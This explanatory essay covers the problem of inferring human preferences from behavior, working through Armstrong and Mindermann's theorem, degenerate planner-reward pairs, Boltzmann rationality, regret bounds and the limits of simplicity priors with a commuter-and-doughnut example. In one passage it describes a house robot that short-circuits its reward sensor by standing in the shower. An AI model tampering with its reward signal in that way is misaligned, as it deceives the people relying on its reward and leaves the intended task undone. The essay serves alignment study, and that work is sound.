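# Can human behavior alone show which model of human irrationality is right?

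## What is an overseer trying to infer from human behavior?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists have practiced it for decades, often to predict how consumers would respond to a new tax or price. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up because a machine meant to help someone needs a description of what counts as help, which is hard to write down even for a task like scrambling an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they share most of their mathematics. Both also face the problem that people make mistakes, so some of what people do is a poor guide to what they want, and an observer isn't told which actions are mistakes.

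An overseer is a person or system that tries to infer what a human wants in order to guide or judge an AI. Suppose the AI is an assistant that runs errands and plans the route home for a commuter who says they want to eat well but buys a doughnut every evening on the way. Perhaps the commuter likes doughnuts and talks about eating well only because people often do. Or perhaps they do want to eat well but lack the self-control to walk past the bakery. If they like doughnuts, the assistant should reserve one before the bakery sells out. If they lack self-control, it should choose a different street. Either action would be close to the worst choice in the other case, and the evening purchases look the same in both.

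Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, had 389 grocery customers in Chicago and Los Angeles order food a week ahead, then surprised them on the doorstep with the chance to exchange up to four items. Forty-six percent exchanged at least one, and the food people ended up with had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories than the food they had ordered. An overseer would have to decide which choice showed what they wanted. Inconsistency lowered the median inconsistent customer's utility (the economist's measure of how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences) by about 5% if judged by the week-ahead preferences, and raised it by about as much if judged by the doorstep preferences. Economists usually side with the earlier order and treat the swap as a lapse, a habit that Sadoff and colleagues describe as "simply tradition". An overseer also can't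 assume that everyone lapses. Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, found no time inconsistency at the level of the whole meal in 3,666 lunch choices at a college canteen.

### Policies, reward functions and planners

Most of the formal vocabulary here comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). A state is the situation a person is in, including everything that bears on their choice, such as being hungry outside a bakery at six in the evening. The state can include the past, so standing there after a week without sugar is a different state from standing there after a week of doughnuts. An action is something the person can do in a state, such as buying a doughnut, walking past, or saying they shouldn't buy one. A policy is a rule that specifies what the person does in every state, including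 a vast number of states that will never come up.

A reward function represents what the human wants by giving a number to each action in each state. Two candidates for the commuter are the doughnut reward function, which gives 1 to buying and 0 to walking past, and the eating-well reward function, which reverses those values. Turning wants into actions also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. The planner p is the process, with all its biases, that takes in a reward function R and outputs a policy π, so p(R) = π.

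A competent planner given the doughnut reward function produces a nightly purchase, and so does a planner that gives in to whatever smells good, given the eating-well reward function. Each combination is a planner-reward pair, also called a decomposition of the policy. A pair is compatible if it produces exactly the policy that the overseer observes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) makes the general point that either a term in the reward function or a bias in the planner can explain any particular behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and claim that every reward function fits every policy under some planner.

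Regret measures what is at stake. It is the value lost, by the true reward function, through not following the best policy:

regret = value of the best policy − value of the policy actually followed

Over thirty evenings, the commuter's policy has a regret of 30 if the eating-well reward function is true, since each purchase forgoes 1, and a regret of zero if the doughnut reward function is true. The overseer's choices can be measured the same way. If the doughnut reward function is true and an assistant steers the commuter away from the bakery every evening, the result is a regret of 30, which is also the most that weakness of will could have caused over the month.

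Inferring a reward function from observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behavior that scores well on it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes in advance that the planner is optimal. Later methods loosened this assumption slightly. According to Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, standard IRL still assumes that people follow the best policy for their goals, plus some random noise in their decisions.

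This is fine for many purposes. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. People know roughly what they are doing when they drive across town, but it is less clear that they do when they design a city or run a company. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the simple error models that work for driving will carry over to those tasks.

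### Why copying the commuter is not enough

An overseer could copy the person's policy without inferring a reward function. This approach, called imitation learning, requires no assumption about whether the person chooses well. But a faithful copy of the commuter, put in charge of the commuter's errands, would buy a doughnut every evening even if the commuter's own purchases were lapses.

Armstrong and Mindermann list several cases in which a reward function serves better than a copied policy: when the AI must outperform humans, when it must work in new surroundings, and when people need to be able to interpret it. The second case would arise if the commuter moved to a town with no bakery but a very good ice-cream stand. A record of doughnut purchases would give the AI little guidance there, while knowing that the commuter wants to eat well, or wants something sweet at six, would give it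 much more. Better data weakens this reason for preferring a reward function, since a complete policy already specifies what the commuter would do at the ice-cream stand, but it doesn't remove the need to outperform the human.

Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" isolates that need. An overseer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the human would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the human wants. It can predict the commuter perfectly, but it can't offer advice, because greater accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the commuter's decisions, it has to know which of their actions to disregard, and that requires a model of their mistakes. Christiano thinks building this model is the main task of IRL when the aim is to surpass human decisions. He also suspects that writing such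 a model is no easier than modeling human behavior completely. That is discouraging, because a reward function was supposed to be simpler than a complete model of behavior.

### Rival models of irrationality

Each model below is a different planner, or family of planners. In the formulas, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, meaning the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards.

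The simplest model is perfect rationality, in which the person always takes the action with the highest value, π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), where "argmax" means "the action that makes this largest". A perfectly rational commuter who buys a doughnut every evening wants the doughnut, all things considered, so the remark about eating well needs another explanation, such as politeness.

Boltzmann rationality adds noise. People choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value:

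P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect rationality (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). If walking past the bakery is better by 1 and β is also 1, the commuter walks past about 73% of the time and slips the rest. This is the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's preferences as uniform noise, when many are systematic.

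With two options and a positive β, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses the better one with probability greater than one half. A commuter who fit this model and preferred to walk past would therefore have less than one chance in a billion of buying a doughnut thirty evenings running, so an overseer who uses the model will conclude with great confidence that the commuter prefers doughnuts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, since a model may predict the smoking very well and still miss what the smoker values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational chooser would need to know the exact value of every action, which is a strange requirement for someone with limited powers of thought.

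Hyperbolic discounting concerns delay. A reward of size A that arrives after a delay D has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls off. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* sets this beside the exponential alternative, V = Ae^(−kD), under which two rewards keep their ranking however far off they are. Under the hyperbolic formula the ranking can flip. Let k be 1 per day, let a doughnut be worth 4 at the moment of eating, and let the benefit of skipping it be worth 10 but arrive three days later. At the bakery door the doughnut wins, 4 to 2.5. A week earlier, skipping wins, 0.91 to 0.5. So the commuter can sincerely plan to skip the doughnut and then buy it, and choices made in advance can sometimes expose the flip.

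Evans and colleagues built a simulated agent much like this one. It sets out for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut store on the way, because it failed to foresee that its preferences would change. A second agent with similar preferences foresees the change and takes a longer route to avoid the store. These simulations don't show whether hyperbolic discounting is the right account of such reversals in real people. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reviews evidence on both sides.

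A person with limited planning depth looks only h steps ahead, so they maximize r₁ + r₂ + … + rₕ, where each r is the reward at one step. At h = 1, the commuter considers only the taste. Their behavior can look a lot like hyperbolic discounting, but they ignore later consequences entirely instead of giving them less weight.

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, starts from the observation that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Chan and colleagues use a simple version in which a person feels a gain r as log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size as −c · log(1 + r). With c = 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. If the commuter has come to expect the nightly doughnut, going without it feels like a loss, and an equal gain in health does not make up for it.

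A person with a false belief still maximizes expected value, but with the wrong probabilities. Perhaps the commuter thinks this bakery's doughnuts are low in sugar. Showing them the label would then help, while a detour would only puzzle them. Rawat and Rust cite researchers who attribute professional tennis players' poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs about what wins points. The researchers could draw that conclusion because they had good grounds to assume that servers want to win, and so to treat the reward function as known.

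People can keep a false belief through confirmation bias, which means giving more weight to evidence that fits what they already think. A commuter who believes that a doughnut helps them sleep remembers the good nights and explains away the bad ones, whereas a careful reasoner would count both.

Banerjee and colleagues model another irrationality, limited attention, as in a driver who plans sensibly but never takes the ice into account. People show a mixture of irrationalities, some of which psychologists have probably not yet discovered, so the right planner for the commuter may combine several of them.

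### What "behavior alone" covers

"Behavior" here means everything the human does or would do, including what they say. This covers what the commuter would buy if doughnuts cost twenty dollars, what they would order a week ahead, whether they would pay for an app that hides the bakery from their map, and how they would answer an hour of questions about these choices. It also covers what they would do under manipulation or coercion, because a policy specifies an action for every situation. The remark about eating well is also an action that the planner produces, like the purchases. It may be a sincere report, or it may be something people say to doctors.

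No actual overseer has this much data, so assuming it makes the overseer's task easier. If behavior still fails to settle the question, watching the commuter for longer will not help.

Behavior leaves out two things. One is the process in the brain that leads to the action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, running one of two programs. In the first, she judges from the cards that she will win, and she wants the money. In the second, she judges from her opponent's confidence that she will lose, and she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Both programs lead her to call the bet. Someone who could read the program might be able to tell which one she is running, even in a hand where both produce the same move.

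The other is any assumption about what counts as a mistake. We can observe that the commuter buys doughnuts and that they say they would rather not. The claim that the purchase is the mistake and the statement is true goes beyond these observations, so someone has to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a claim a normative assumption, meaning one that favors one compatible pair over another although both predict the same behavior. Chan and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to test how well a machine can recover the wants of irrational people. They used simulated people, partly because real people's true reward functions aren't known. An experimenter would first have had to infer each subject's reward function, using some assumption about how that subject goes wrong, and if the assumption was false, the test would not reveal it.

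## Why does any set of goals fit the same behavior?

When Christiano posed the easy goal inference problem in 2015, he expected ordinary progress in AI to yield good predictors of human behavior, and he asked what an overseer with such a predictor would still lack. It would have no way to score its answers about what a person wants. Engineers normally improve a model by comparing its predictions with what happened and keeping whatever reduces the error. In one model, the commuter loves doughnuts and has good self-control, while in another, the commuter wants to eat well but has no self-control. Both models correctly predict a doughnut every evening, which leaves no error to reduce, so more training will never favor one over the other. Greater accuracy only makes a model better at imitating behavior.

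Christiano allowed that cognitive science might one day separate wants from mistakes, but he thought we would more likely learn that the question "wasn't well defined." A principled answer to what the human brain optimizes would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what the commuter wants help with. These were guesses, but Armstrong and Mindermann later proved part of the worry as a theorem.

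### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an overseer that already knows the human's policy and environment perfectly. The policy picks one action in each state, and a reward function can be any assignment of numbers between −1 and 1 to actions in states. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
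2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The proof of part 1 uses a planner that ignores its input and outputs π for every reward function, so it outputs π when given R. Part 2 only states what "can produce" means. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first proof trivial and the second "even more trivial".

To illustrate the theorem, suppose the commuter faces a single choice between two options, and the overseer considers only two reward functions, the doughnut one and the eating-well one. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are four planners.

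| Planner | With the doughnut reward function | With the eating-well reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | buys | walks past |
| Contrary | walks past | buys |
| Always buys | buys | buys |
| Never buys | walks past | walks past |

Four planners and two reward functions make eight pairs. The commuter buys the doughnut, which rules out four of them. Two of the remaining pairs contain the doughnut reward function (with the sensible planner and with the one that always buys), and two contain the eating-well reward function (with the contrary planner and with the one that always buys). The purchase therefore favors neither reward function. The same is true for any finite number of states, actions and reward functions. If every planner counts equally, each reward function has an equal share of the compatible pairs, however long the record of behavior.

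An overseer can get further by giving some planners more credence than others. Write P(p) for its credence in planner p before it sees any behavior. The probability of the policy under a given reward function is then

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

If the overseer gives the sensible planner a credence of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, the purchase has a probability of 0.8 under the doughnut reward function and 0.2 under the eating-well one, so it favors doughnuts by four to one. If the overseer swaps the credences of the sensible and contrary planners, the same purchase favors eating well by four to one. The purchase gives the overseer no reason to prefer one set of credences to the other.

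Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the is-ought problem. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without a further premise. Here behavior is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the assumption about the planner is the further premise. The comparison is a little loose, since what the commuter wants looks like a fact, and scientists often infer hidden facts from visible ones. It fits better once the overseer calls the purchase a lapse, because that judges the purchase against a standard. There may also be no hidden fact to find. A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a forum version of the argument, observed that if people aren't really composed of a planner and a reward function, no decomposition is the true one. Some decompositions are more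 useful than others, but ranking them requires a standard of usefulness.

### Building pairs mechanically

Anyone with a copy of the policy could build some compatible pairs mechanically, without knowing anything about people. These are the degenerate pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann construct three. We can check them by giving the commuter a second habit, leaving their umbrella on the train. The policy is now to leave the umbrella in one state and buy the doughnut in another.

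The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), combines the planner from the proof with a reward function that is zero everywhere. It models a commuter who wants nothing but still follows π, because p_π outputs π for every reward function, including zero.

The greedy pair is (p_g, R_π). In each state, the reward function R_π assigns 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, so buying the doughnut gets a reward of 1 and so does leaving the umbrella behind. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, p_g(R)(s) = argmax R(s, a). Since only the policy's action has a reward of 1 in each state, the planner outputs π. Under this pair, the commuter wants to do everything they do, including forgetting the umbrella, and never makes a mistake.

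The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under −R_π, buying the doughnut and abandoning the umbrella each earn −1, while the alternatives earn 0. The planner therefore buys the doughnut and abandons the umbrella. This pair describes a commuter who dislikes everything they do, but does it because they always choose the worst available option. In symbols, −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

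No one would believe any of these accounts of a real commuter, but an assistant that adopted one would act on it. With a reward function of zero, it would have no reason to do anything. With R_π, it would keep the umbrella on the train, and with −R_π, it would do anything except what the commuter does. How well the commuter is doing also depends on the account. Regret is zero under the indifferent and greedy pairs, but under the anti-greedy pair the commuter loses 1 at every step.

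The double reversal works on any compatible pair. Suppose (p, R) is a perceptive friend's account of the commuter, with p correctly describing all the commuter's weaknesses and R all the commuter's wants. Then (−p, −R) fits the commuter's behavior equally well.

### The same 73 percent

Planners with a more familiar form produce the same difficulty. Suppose the commuter buys a doughnut on 73% of evenings. The odds of buying are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Under Boltzmann rationality this logarithm equals β times the difference in value:

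log [P(buy) / P(walk past)] = β × [Q(buy) − Q(walk past)]

The overseer has one observed number and two unknowns. It learns that their product is 1, and many combinations have that product.

| β | Q(buy) − Q(walk past) | What the commuter is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | prefers the doughnut, and is somewhat unreliable |
| 2 | 0.5 | prefers the doughnut half as strongly, and is more reliable |
| −1 | −1 | prefers to walk past, and tends to choose the worse option |

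All three rows predict 73%, with no difference between them at any level of precision. Yet the assistant should reserve a doughnut if β is 1 or 2 and choose another street if β is −1. Researchers usually require β to be positive, which is sensible, but they did not derive that requirement from observed behavior.

A perfect fit also does not show that a person is Boltzmann-rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the model to sequences of choices and finds that any policy giving every action some probability can be explained as Boltzmann-rational. The method is to set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the commuter, this gives log 0.73 = −0.31 for buying and log 0.27 = −1.31 for walking past. The exponential in the Boltzmann formula undoes the logarithm, so the model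 returns 73% and 27%. The same rewards would fit a commuter who hates doughnuts but buys them just as often because of a lack of self-control. If a person does not choose in the Boltzmann way, the method still yields a definite reward function, but it may not be theirs.

Part 2 of Theorem 1 shows that for any policy a planner can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce it. The Boltzmann planner can produce almost any policy, so when an overseer assumes Boltzmann rationality, a perfect fit to the data does not test that assumption.

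### What watching in more environments can settle

Researchers knew well before Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior leaves the reward function uncertain, even when the person is perfectly rational. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished uncertainty due to how the reward function is written from uncertainty due to too little experimentation.

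Rescaling changes only how the reward function is written. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which behavior is best. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states describe the same wants as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The rows with β at 1 and at 2 differ in this way. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but an assistant serving one person doesn't need to remove it. It would matter if the assistant had to weigh the commuter's wishes against someone else's.

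Amin and Singh treat a constant reward function as another unavoidable case, because every policy is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything. They don't require their algorithm to identify such a person.

Observing behavior in too few environments causes a more serious ambiguity. Suppose that on the way home a commuter can turn left through a park or right along the high street, and has no preference between them. A second, invented reward function gives 5 for turning left and subtracts 5 for leaving the park. Both routes total zero, so it fits the commuter's walks as well as the true reward function does. Then the council reroutes the left turn around the park to the high street. Turning left still earns 5, but the commuter never enters the park and so never loses the 5. The invented reward function now predicts that the commuter will turn left every time, while the true one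 predicts no preference. An overseer can tell which is right by watching for a few more weeks.

Invented reward functions of this kind have a general form. Choose any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ E[h(next state)] − h(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards and E[·] is the average over what might happen next. The added terms cancel along any path, apart from a fixed amount set by the starting point, so the best policy stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavior in a single environment never narrows the reward function beyond this, however rich the data. As long as the environment stays fixed, the remaining ambiguity does little harm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* includes a proof that, for a Boltzmann-rational person, the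 log-probability reward function gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true one.

Observing the person in new environments removes the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a proof that behavior in two environments can identify the reward function up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design the environments needs only a small, logarithmic number of them. Both results take the person's rationality as given.

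Without that assumption, no set of environments is enough to determine how a person is irrational. Suppose a person always follows the policy that is worst by their own reward function R. The worst policy for R is the best policy for −R, so in every environment they act exactly as a rational person with reward function −R would. Amin and Singh's method therefore returns −R however many experiments are run, with no sign of the error. Theorem 1 covers every other kind of irrationality too. The environment can be treated as part of the state, so the person's behavior across all possible environments is just a longer policy, and for any reward function, some planner produces that policy.

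### How much an overseer could lose

Suppose an assistant must act without knowing which reward function is true. Over thirty evenings, it reserves a doughnut on k of them and steers the commuter away from the bakery on the other 30 − k. Its regret is 30 − k if the doughnut reward function is true and k if the eating-well reward function is true. The larger of these is at least 15 for any k. No plan's regret can exceed 30, so no plan can guarantee a regret of less than half the maximum.

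The general bound has the same form. Let π now be the assistant's policy:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. The reward π earns under −R is the negative of what it earns under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the highest and lowest rewards any policy could earn under R. At least one of those regrets is therefore at least half the gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

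In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal", but the bound guarantees only half the maximum. The assistant in the bakery case can limit its regret to that half by alternating evenings. An overseer that settles on one reward function and pursues it wholeheartedly can lose everything, as it would by reserving thirty doughnuts for someone who wanted to stop eating them. These are worst cases, and an overseer that thinks people rarely want the reverse of what they seem to want can expect to do far better on average, but it would be relying on a belief about planners.

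The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with unreliable reward signals. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot does badly if it stays in the shower and that reading is false, but the reading it gets for baking cakes might be the false one instead. With no limit on how the sensor might fail, the robot has no way to decide. In the human case, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor because it stands between what the person wants and what the overseer sees. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar bound that applies whenever the set of possible reward functions is varied enough, so the problem can arise even if the overseer rules out some conceivable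 reward functions.

A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, complained that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this part of it. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier setting was unrelated to reward inference. The reviewer still saw little novelty in the bound and advised them to emphasize their simplicity result instead. The reviewer seems right about the bound, because very little work remains once the planner replaces the sensor. The published paper credits Everitt and colleagues with the proof.

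### Is the theorem trivial?

A theorem that allows any planner can look like a trick. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "not surprising" when nothing restricts the planner, and Everitt and colleagues concede the same about theirs. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that there are many natural restrictions. That morning the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. One such observation seems enough to rule out any reward function under which they wanted to be stabbed. If so, the need for assumptions would be interesting but not a strong argument against inverse reinforcement learning.

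Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a vast number would remain, and anyone who added enough examples to reach the right one would in effect be writing it by hand. The commenter replied, fairly, that each test removes many reward functions at once. But the knife test does not remove the greedy pair, because R_π rewards making the sandwich. The test also relies on the assumption that making the sandwich was not a mistake. Almost everyone would grant this about the sandwich, but whether the doughnut is a mistake is what the overseer is trying to find out.

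People can also disagree about an agent's goals without invoking an absurd planner. Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons and changes buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. The switch may override what the agent wants, as coercive brain surgery would. It may free the agent to do what it wanted all along, as a release from tiresome social obligations would. Or it may change which button the agent enjoys. Each reading implies a different reward function, and all three fit the agent's program, which Armstrong has written out in full.

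The theorem therefore implies that more data will not help an overseer tell whether someone loves doughnuts or has a weak will. To favor one explanation, the overseer needs to restrict the possible planners, the reward functions, or both, such as by permitting only a short list of biases or by generally preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must already rely on such restrictions, because they judge one another's wants and lapses every day and often agree.

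Researchers also supply restrictions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behavior alone is not enough and describes studies that measure how people err on tasks where the experimenter already knows the reward function. One of these studies estimates a driver's skill by assuming that drivers do not want to hit obstacles. That assumption is hard to dispute, but it did not come from the driving data, where a skilled driver trying to hit obstacles would look like a very bad driver trying to avoid them.

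## Does preferring the simplest explanation break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest account that fits the facts, does not help rule out the degenerate pairs. These pairs do look like explanations the razor should rule out, since a commuter who enjoys leaving umbrellas on trains seems more complicated than one who forgets them.

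### What a simplicity prior normally does

To apply the razor, an overseer needs a measure of simplicity. The usual formal choice is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 2^(−K), so every extra bit of complexity halves it.

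A simplicity prior usually makes learning possible despite "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when every possibility counts equally. Suppose the commuter has bought a doughnut on thirty evenings and the overseer wants to predict the next evening. Half of all conceivable records that begin with thirty doughnuts continue with another and half don't, so an overseer that counts them equally has learned nothing about what comes next. But "buy every evening" is a shorter program than "buy for thirty evenings, then stop", which has to include the number thirty. A simplicity prior favors shorter programs, so an overseer that uses one expects another doughnut.

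*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It also quotes a recent defense by Sterkenburg, who justifies Occam's razor as a means to successful learning without assuming that the truth is simple. Armstrong and Mindermann don't need to take a side, because they let the overseer use the razor and examine what follows.

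In ordinary prediction, the data can correct a bad prior. Suppose the prior favors a false hypothesis by ten bits, a factor of 1,024. If the true hypothesis gives each evening's events twice the probability that the false one does, the two are equally probable after ten evenings, and after ten more the true one is 1,024 times as probable. Enough data also outweighs the choice of programming language used to measure complexity. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes a hypothesis's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program in one language that can run programs written in the other.

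Compatible pairs never receive this correction, because they all predict every evening perfectly. The overseer's odds between two of them stay where the prior put them:

P(p, R | π) / P(p′, R′ | π) = 2^(K(p′, R′) − K(p, R))

Everything then depends on which pair has the shorter program.

### Converting one pair into another

The argument starts from the observation that short programs can turn one planner-reward pair into another. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations.

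| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| f₁(p) = (p, 0) | attaches the zero reward function to a planner |
| f₂(R) = (p_g, R) | attaches the greedy planner to a reward function |
| f₃(p, R) = p(R) | runs the planner on the reward function to get a policy |
| f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R) | negates both parts |
| f₅(π) = p_π | makes a planner that outputs π whatever its input |
| f₆(π) = R_π | makes a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does |

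The perceptive friend's account of the commuter is a pair that includes all the commuter's wants and weaknesses. Applying f₃ to this pair gives the commuter's policy. Applying f₅ and then f₁ to the policy gives the indifferent pair, in which the commuter wants nothing. Applying f₆ and then f₂ to the policy instead gives the greedy pair, and applying f₄ to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair. The same steps work on any compatible pair.

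How many bits these steps take depends on the programming language. Anyone can invent a language in which the friend's account is the single character "0" and every other pair needs a very long description, so that the razor favors the friend's account. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions, the three that produce the degenerate pairs and the plain negation f₄. They call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions ever adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair, and reasonable if its c is one that "we feel is intuitively low enough". Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. Finding the action with the highest reward, for instance, takes a loop and a comparison.

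The result depends heavily on the definition, which assumes that the conversions add little complexity. Given that assumption, the propositions follow almost at once. The NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft also complained that its version of the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound, which the published paper doesn't give. A few lines of code come to perhaps a thousand bits, which is tiny compared with a full description of how a human behaves in every situation. But a simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of a thousand bits changes the probability by a factor of 2^1000.

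### Propositions 7 and 8

In a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with the policy (Proposition 7). This holds whatever the shortest pair is, because converting it into a degenerate pair adds at most c bits. For example, if the shortest pair has a program a million bits long and c is 1,000, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,001,000 bits.

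The umbrella-lover is a simple explanation. A program can express the reward function R_π as "1 for whatever the policy does", without listing each peculiar taste, and the greedy planner takes only a line or two of code. Nearly all the length comes from describing the policy, which every compatible pair must contain enough information to produce.

By Proposition 8, any compatible pair (p, R) and its double reversal (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c bits in a c-reasonable language. This is because negating either pair gives the other and adds at most c bits.

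On the friend's account, the commuter wants to eat well but has a weak will. On the negated account, the commuter wants to eat badly, gets the sign of that preference wrong and so tries to eat well, then fails through weakness of will and ends up with the doughnut they wanted. Nobody would say this about a real person, yet its program differs from the friend's by only two changes of sign. An assistant that believed the negated account would consistently work against the commuter.

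Proposition 8 seems the more serious of the two results. An overseer might find a principled way to discard the degenerate pairs, but the true pair, like every other, would still have a negation.

### What ten bits can decide

Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can still get very different weights under a simplicity prior. If the negated pair is ten bits longer than the original, it gets 1/1,024 of the weight. If c is 1,000, Proposition 8 allows one pair to get 2^1000 times the weight of the other. So the two propositions don't show that a simplicity prior leaves the overseer undecided. An optimist might even hope that the prior favors the right pair, because the negated pair has two extra minus signs.

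But which pair contains the minus signs depends on the language. Suppose the commuter has a colleague who always chooses the snack with the least sugar. The natural account is that the colleague wants to avoid sugar and chooses the best available option, while the negated account is that the colleague wants sugar and chooses the worst. Suppose also that a minus sign adds five bits to a description, and consider three languages that differ only in what they have built in.

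| Built into the language | Signs needed for "avoids sugar, chooses the best" | Signs needed for "wants sugar, chooses the worst" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "highest" and "amount of sugar" | 1 | 1 | even |
| "lowest" and "amount of sugar" | 2 | 0 | 1,024 to 1 for wanting sugar |
| "highest" and "absence of sugar" | 0 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 for avoiding sugar |

None of these languages is contrived. Economists usually write about maximizing utility, while engineers who train neural networks usually write about minimizing loss, and neither habit is evidence about the colleague. In a prediction problem, a couple of weeks of observation would erase a ten-bit difference. Here the difference is permanent, so once an overseer fixes a language, it gets an answer whose confidence comes from that language. Someone could choose a language that writes wants as positive numbers and has a built-in command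 for choosing the best. That would be a reasonable normative assumption, but calling it simplicity hides the fact that someone made it.

### Conjecture 9

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity, but other pairs could too. If the sensible account of the commuter were also at or near the minimum, an overseer that preferred short programs might still find it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture otherwise. In Conjecture 9, they propose that a "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, has a complexity well above the minimum. They argue for this but don't prove it, and they note that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem by itself.

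They first argue that a sensible pair has to specify a lot. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that irrelevant information, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed what those people would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this anchoring bias is for each person and each kind of purchase, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, a sensible pair implies a regret in every state, so it contains a vast table of numbers describing how badly the person is choosing. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, since each gives the same regret in every state. Judging bias can be complex even though it feels easy to us, just as social skills feel easy but are notoriously hard to write down as a program.

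Their next reason is that the policy does not seem to determine these numbers. Judgments of rationality vary between cultures and within them. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices between certain gambles were rational, they got conflicting answers, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can alter how people assess their own values. A particular decomposition therefore contains information about the person who made it, in addition to the information in the policy.

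Finally, people have searched for thousands of years for a simple rule for inferring what people want from what they do, without finding one that others accept. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, and it assumes that people choose rationally.

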